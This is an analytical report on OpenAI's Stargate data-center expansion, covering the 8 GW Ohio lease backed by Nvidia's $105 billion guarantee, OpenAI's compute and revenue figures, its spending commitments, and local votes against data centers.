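On August 17, 2026, OpenAI agreed to the largest lease, for about 8 GW at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium-enrichment plant. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first 800 MW is due in 2028 and can run largely on existing grid equipment. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction is to continue through 2032.

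OpenAI is leasing 8 GW of IT power, but some reports, including Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, give the size of the campus as 10 GW, which is a figure for power generation. SoftBank and SB Energy plan to build at least 10 GW of new generation, which, according to SB Energy (2026), will support the 8 GW of IT power. The leased capacity is almost ten times Abilene's IT power. At Nvidia's estimate, it would cost $400 billion to $480 billion, nearly as much as all of Stargate was expected to cost as of January 2025.

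Altman called it "a huge site" with enough computing power to help millions of people. SB Energy has to borrow against the rent of a tenant with no investment-grade credit rating. So Nvidia, whose chips will fill the site, has agreed to backstop the first 4.25 GW, with an option to cover the rest.

#### How the backstop works

Nvidia guarantees a minimum value for each lease. Its obligation begins if OpenAI misses lease payments or becomes insolvent and defaults. SB Energy would then try to find another tenant or sell the property, and Nvidia would generally pay the difference if SB Energy recovered less than the guaranteed minimum, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. For example, if a lease's guaranteed value were $10 billion and a replacement tenant's lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. Its total payments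 across all the leases cannot exceed $105 billion.

Nvidia's only direct investment in the deal is $1.5 billion for a stake in SB Energy. Its $105 billion guarantee covers land, power and buildings, not chips, and takes effect only as leases begin, from 2028. It ends after 20 years, or sooner if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) seems right to conclude from that last condition that the guarantee is a substitute for the credit rating OpenAI lacks.

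OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays out. State of AI objects that this promise comes due only when OpenAI has already failed to pay its rent. That is mostly correct, but OpenAI could miss payments and later recover, and even in a bankruptcy Nvidia could claim a share of what was left. Still, Nvidia can't count on getting most of $105 billion back that way.

How much Nvidia could lose depends on whether another company would want the site. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that other AI companies and cloud providers could use the capacity. State of AI replies that if OpenAI were insolvent, demand for AI data centers would probably be weak too. That would depend on why OpenAI failed. If it lost customers to rivals, those rivals might need the space, much as Microsoft took the site that OpenAI gave up next to Abilene. If the whole industry had overbuilt,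 finding a tenant for several gigawatts in rural Ohio would be very hard. Nvidia has not published the guaranteed minimum values, so outsiders cannot estimate its likely loss in either case.

#### Who depends on whom

Nvidia had considered guaranteeing about $250 billion. When that figure became public in July, its shares fell about 4.5% during the day because investors worried about circular financing, in which a supplier helps fund demand for its own products. Huang rejected the charge, writing, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but the arrangement is still at least partly circular, because lenders are financing the buildings partly on the strength of Nvidia's credit and the buildings will hold Nvidia's chips.

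SB Energy also granted OpenAI warrants, which are rights to acquire shares, in return for OpenAI becoming a tenant. The warrants were worth $5.5 billion by the end of June, and some depend on SB Energy reaching particular market values, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. The deal resembles Brockman's agreement with AMD.

SB Energy is taking a considerable risk on OpenAI. As of late August, it had no data centers in operation, about 800 MW under construction, and nearly 9 GW under contract, according to a draft prospectus described by 李 in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*. Most of the contracted capacity was in Ohio, where construction had not started. The company hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion in an IPO as early as September, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reports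 that the offering could slip into 2027.

The power supply is also at an early stage. The full plan calls for 9.2 GW of gas generation, but the plant now under review would provide only about 2 GW. Its developer wants to start construction in early 2027 and begin operating in phases from the third quarter of 2028. Ohio regulators still have to approve the plant and a roughly 50-mile transmission line. The first 800 MW is much more likely to arrive on time than the rest because it depends little on the new plant and line.

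### Progress toward 10 GW

The table shows total facility power for the first seven sites, using Epoch AI's estimates from April 2026. The Georgia figure is the power OpenAI has contracted from the utility, and the Ohio figure is IT power.

| Site | Owner or developer of the buildings | Chip owner | Planned power | Operating power and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital; Lancium owns the land | Oracle | 1.2 GW | 618 MW IT (September 2026); 824 MW IT estimated (November 2026) |
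| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW | 0 (July 2026) |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | 0 (April 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank, under 2025 plans | 1.2 GW | 0 (August 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | 0 (April 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | 0 (May 2026) |
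| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank, under 2025 plans | Under 0.3 GW | 0 (April 2026) |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | — | 3.2 GW | 0; first phase due 2028 |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | — | 8 GW IT | 0; first 800 MW due 2028 |

The first seven sites add up to a little over 9 GW, just short of the 10 GW that the partners said they had promised. Georgia brings OpenAI's planned total to about 12.5 GW, and Ohio brings it to over 20 GW, more than twice the promised capacity.

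Far less of the promised 10 GW is running. If Epoch AI is right about the last two buildings in Abilene, the site provides about 12% of the 10 GW if the promise referred to total facility power, or 8% if it referred to IT power. Almost half of the four years announced in January 2025 have passed. Epoch AI expects most of the other early sites to be completed in the last quarter of 2028, so a delay of even a few months would push them past the original deadline.

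## The executives' case for so much computing power

The US sites in OpenAI's plans total more than 20 GW, while in 2025 the company had about 1.9 GW from all its suppliers. Altman, Brockman and Friar have each publicly explained why it needs so much more. Altman talks mostly about what AI could do for people, Brockman about technical progress and unmet demand, and Friar about revenue.

### Altman

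In *Abundant Intelligence*, a short essay from September 2025, Altman says he expects almost everyone to want more AI working for them and thinks access to it may one day count as a human right. He suggests that 10 GW of computing power might be enough either to find a cure for cancer or to work out personal tutoring for every student on earth. If OpenAI runs short of compute, he says, it will have to choose between such uses, and no one wants to make that choice.

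The trade-off is real, since a chip busy with one job can't do another. Altman's example explains why more compute is better than less, but he gives no reason why either result would take 10 GW rather than 1 or 100. Curing cancer would also take laboratory work and clinical trials.

Altman also wants "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week." That would be 52 GW a year, enough to complete all 30 GW of OpenAI's 2025 commitments in seven months. At Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $2.6 trillion to $3.1 trillion a year. This is an aspiration that Altman says will take years to reach.

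He was more specific in a post on X on November 6, 2025. According to CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025), he wrote that OpenAI was looking at about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years and would end 2025 with annualized revenue above $20 billion. He argued that OpenAI had to commit early because large projects take years to build, and that it was already limiting customers' use and delaying features. He wrote that the risk of having too little compute was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much."

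The usage limits are good evidence of a shortage in 2025 but little evidence of one in 2030, when much of the new capacity is due. Altman has a weaker case for his claim that a shortage is also a more serious risk than excess capacity. A shortage would reduce OpenAI's sales and slow its research, whereas too many long leases could bankrupt it. He accepted that possibility, writing, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." If OpenAI failed, its landlords, lenders and suppliers would lose money too.

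OpenAI repeated the argument as a company in April 2026, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. It said it had added more than 3 GW of US capacity in 90 days, which must have meant contracted capacity, and that building faster was "the only responsible way" to meet demand.

### Brockman

Brockman begins his argument with the technology, telling Goldman in 2025 that "there's no bend in the scaling laws." Scaling laws describe a pattern researchers have found in training, where models' errors decline along a smooth, predictable curve as developers use larger models, more data and more compute. If the curve hasn't bent, a larger training run should still produce a better model.

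That is a reason to build, but it also implies rising costs, because each equal improvement takes a larger addition of compute than the one before. The curve also does not show how much customers will pay for a better model.

Brockman bases his case for more computing power on demand, which he calls an "avalanche." He said that with ten times the compute, OpenAI might not have ten times the revenue, but he didn't think it would be far off. In October 2025 he conceded to Heath (*OpenAI's Stargate Man*, 2025) that he saw "a lot of froth" in the market, though "with serious fundamentals underneath."

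Brockman has an obvious interest in defending the deals he negotiated, but his argument for so much computing power predates them. He recalled that in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, OpenAI's projections suggested that it might need $10 billion worth of hardware.

### Friar's figures

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a January 2026 post, Friar wrote that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute" and tried to quantify the relationship. Her revenue figures are annualized, meaning they project the current rate of sales over a full year. When sales are growing quickly, this gives a much higher number than the revenue a company actually collected that year. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives the revenue OpenAI actually collected in 2024 and 2025.

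| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Per GW | Actual revenue | Per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion | — | — |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion | $3.7 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion | $13.07 billion | $6.9 billion |

Friar's arithmetic is correct. Compute grew 9.5-fold in two years and annualized revenue grew about tenfold, so annualized revenue stayed at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Actual revenue per gigawatt was about a third lower but also fairly steady. If the $10 billion ratio held, ten times the 2025 capacity would bring in about $200 billion a year, as Brockman's claim implies.

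However, the figures do not show that the compute caused the revenue. Revenue also leads to more compute, because OpenAI buys compute for the customers it expects and pays for some of it with customers' money. Friar describes this loop herself. ChatGPT's popularity could also have increased both. And with only three data points, anything else at OpenAI that tripled each year would match revenue equally well.

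A better test would be a period when compute grew and demand did not, and the fall of 2026 comes close. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, while the last two buildings in Abilene probably came into use. Insiders said revenue stalled because customers weren't spending more, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Two months is a short time, and new buildings don't earn money immediately. Still, OpenAI seems to have been short of demand rather than compute during those months, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of compute as "the literal key to increasing revenue."

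The comparison with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also weakens the claim. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI, in a memo to investors, estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW in 2025 and would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026, and called its own lead "materially ahead and widening." Yet Landymore describes OpenAI as falling behind Anthropic despite having more compute, because Anthropic runs a leaner business and dominates sales to companies. Anthropic might have grown even faster with more compute, since Kim found that heavy demand often made its Claude models unavailable.

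### What a gigawatt costs

The original Stargate promise of $500 billion for 10 GW works out to $50 billion per gigawatt. The later commitments of $1.4 trillion for about 30 GW work out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. The partners' September 2025 plans of more than $400 billion for nearly 7 GW work out to about $57 billion.

These figures are close to one another and to Nvidia's estimate, so the companies probably calculated the headline amounts by multiplying gigawatts by a standard cost per gigawatt. But some of the figures may be construction costs and others total rent, which also has to cover the owner's interest and profit.

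At $10 billion of annualized revenue per gigawatt, OpenAI would need five years to match a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, before paying for electricity or staff. By then many of the chips would be out of date. Leasing spreads the cost over time but doesn't remove it. For the investment to pay off, OpenAI probably has to earn more from each gigawatt than it did from 2023 to 2025, or spend less on each one.

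### Whether OpenAI can pay

In January 2025, Musk questioned SoftBank's funding. Since then, the larger question has been whether OpenAI can afford its own commitments, and its spending target has changed several times.

| Date | Amount | Period | What it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | Infrastructure commitments | $175 billion |
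| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | Compute | $120 billion |
| July 2026, press report | $750 billion | To 2030 | Infrastructure | $150 billion |
| July 2026, presentation | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | $171 billion |

The averages for the last three rows assume five years of spending from 2026. OpenAI presented the February target as a moderation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The $750 billion figure was 25% higher than that target. It was causing some unease inside OpenAI, according to *OpenAI flambe* (Rochefort, 2026). The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation, obtained by the Financial Times, that OpenAI prepared for a computing deal.

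Stan warns that the categories may differ, which could explain part of the increase. The periods also differ, so although the total fell by more than half, from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, the annual average fell by less than a third. By July, the average was almost back to its earlier level. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have planned to spend more of the $1.4 trillion in the later years.

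In the same presentation, OpenAI projected that revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. That is about 77% a year, well below the company's recent rate but very fast for a company of that size. At Friar's ratio, $350 billion in revenue would also require about 35 GW.

OpenAI expected its spending between 2026 and 2030 to exceed the cash it took in by $278 billion, down from about $305 billion in its May projection. Stan explains that this shortfall can shrink while compute spending rises because partners finance much of the construction. However, OpenAI will have to repay them through its rent.

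Later reports showed OpenAI's finances worsening. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), spending accelerated in the second half of 2026, and the company was on track to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Revenue stalled after what Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, describes as a poor launch for OpenAI's newest model. Landymore reports that annualized revenue in November was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for and puts its operating loss for the last quarter at $13.5 billion. The company was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

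OpenAI replied that it was still in "the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential and that its advertising business was growing rapidly. In 2025 Altman had listed other future sources of income, including consumer devices, robotics and selling spare computing power. One weak model launch does not settle what OpenAI will earn in 2030, and any of these businesses could become large, but OpenAI will owe rent on its data centers even if they fail.

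### Friar's backstop remark

Friar caused a controversy over this problem on November 5, 2025. At a Wall Street Journal conference, she complained that there was not "enough exuberance about AI," as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025) reported. She also supported a government guarantee for AI investment, saying a backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

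She retracted the remark that night. She posted that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop" and that her use of the word had "muddied the point." She said she had meant that government and industry should expand industrial capacity together. The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want" guarantees for its data centers. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States, which he considered a different matter.

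The retraction is not entirely convincing, because Friar had correctly explained how a guarantee would help, which goes beyond choosing an unfortunate word. She was probably describing something OpenAI would have found useful and then discovered how unpopular it was. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, later wrote to the company that she was concerned it was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees." OpenAI did need a guarantor for its largest lease, in Ohio, but it found one in the private sector, Nvidia.

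### Whether efficiency makes the data centers unnecessary

OpenAI says AI is also getting cheaper to run. In July 2026 Friar wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* that one of the company's models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. Better software around the same model also raised its score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. If OpenAI could do all its work with a sixth of the compute, tasks that would otherwise need 10 GW would need less than 2 GW.

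Most work will probably not improve that much, because this was a single test and shortening the output does not cut compute by the same proportion. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that help them find more efficient methods.

Friar replies with the Jevons paradox, which she cited in August 2026 in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because they made coal worth using for more purposes. Friar expects that as AI gets cheaper, companies will likewise use it for more work, such as reviewing every contract instead of a few.

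The paradox holds only if use grows faster than efficiency. After OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in July 2026, customers had to buy five times as much to keep revenue from that model the same. For OpenAI to also need more compute, their use had to grow by a larger factor than compute per task fell.

Friar's figures partly support her argument. OpenAI used 9.5 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2023, even though AI became far more efficient. Revenue per gigawatt barely changed, so the efficiency gains seem to have gone into lower prices, free use and more demanding models. The Jevons paradox can explain why OpenAI would fill its data centers, but not how it would earn enough from them.

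Friar has also become more careful about size. In her July post she wrote that AI infrastructure "is not valuable because it is large" and that OpenAI should add capacity "against credible demand." This is easier to defend than Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week. But it implies that OpenAI should build less if demand is lower than expected, and long leases make that difficult.

### Local opposition

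Even if OpenAI has the money and the customers, it still needs places that will accept its data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and went against the industry on all but one, according to TMTPost's *选举结果不改OpenAI扩张计划*. The election site Ballotpedia counts 46 of 47 because it includes six earlier votes, according to EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026).

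Gioino (2026) argues in *The midterms didn't stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* that voters wanted limits rather than bans. That is true of Perry, Ohio, where 87% voted to require financial guarantees and noise limits from large developers seeking tax breaks. But voters in Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centers larger than 25 MW by 79% to 21%. A limit like Sunbury's amounts to a ban for a company building on OpenAI's scale, because a single building in Abilene has about 100 MW of IT power.

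The most common complaint about data centers concerns electricity bills. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control and the speed of expansion. A year earlier, Brockman had told Goldman that many figures about data centers' effects on communities were "definitely not accurate," and that OpenAI would show people the benefits over time.

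OpenAI has published two different figures for water use in Abilene. In April 2026 it compared the cooling system's annual use to that of about four households. *Stargate Community* cites the mayor's statement that the site will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. Abilene has perhaps 50,000 households, and half a day's use by all of them would supply about 70 households for a year. The mayor's figure may include water for purposes other than cooling. Both amounts are small for a city of that size.

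Three days after the vote, Friar told CNBC that OpenAI would keep investing "to meet customer demand" and keep building relationships with communities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). The company had published a National Community Compact the day before. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, lists its main promises:

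- OpenAI will pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers require, and provide financial assurances to protect other customers if it delays or cancels a project.
- It will reduce its power use when demand on the grid is especially high.
- It will stop using broad nondisclosure agreements with local officials, and will publish construction plans and noise projections before building.

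OpenAI told Gioino that it had worked on the compact for months and was already making many of these promises at its sites. The promises address the complaint about electricity bills, and the financial assurances resemble what voters in Perry had just demanded. But the compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI leases most of its Stargate capacity. In Ohio, where SB Energy will own and operate the data center, OpenAI has promised a separate compact and an annual report on local hiring, water and energy. Residents near the other leased sites will depend more on what Oracle, Vantage and the other developers agree to.
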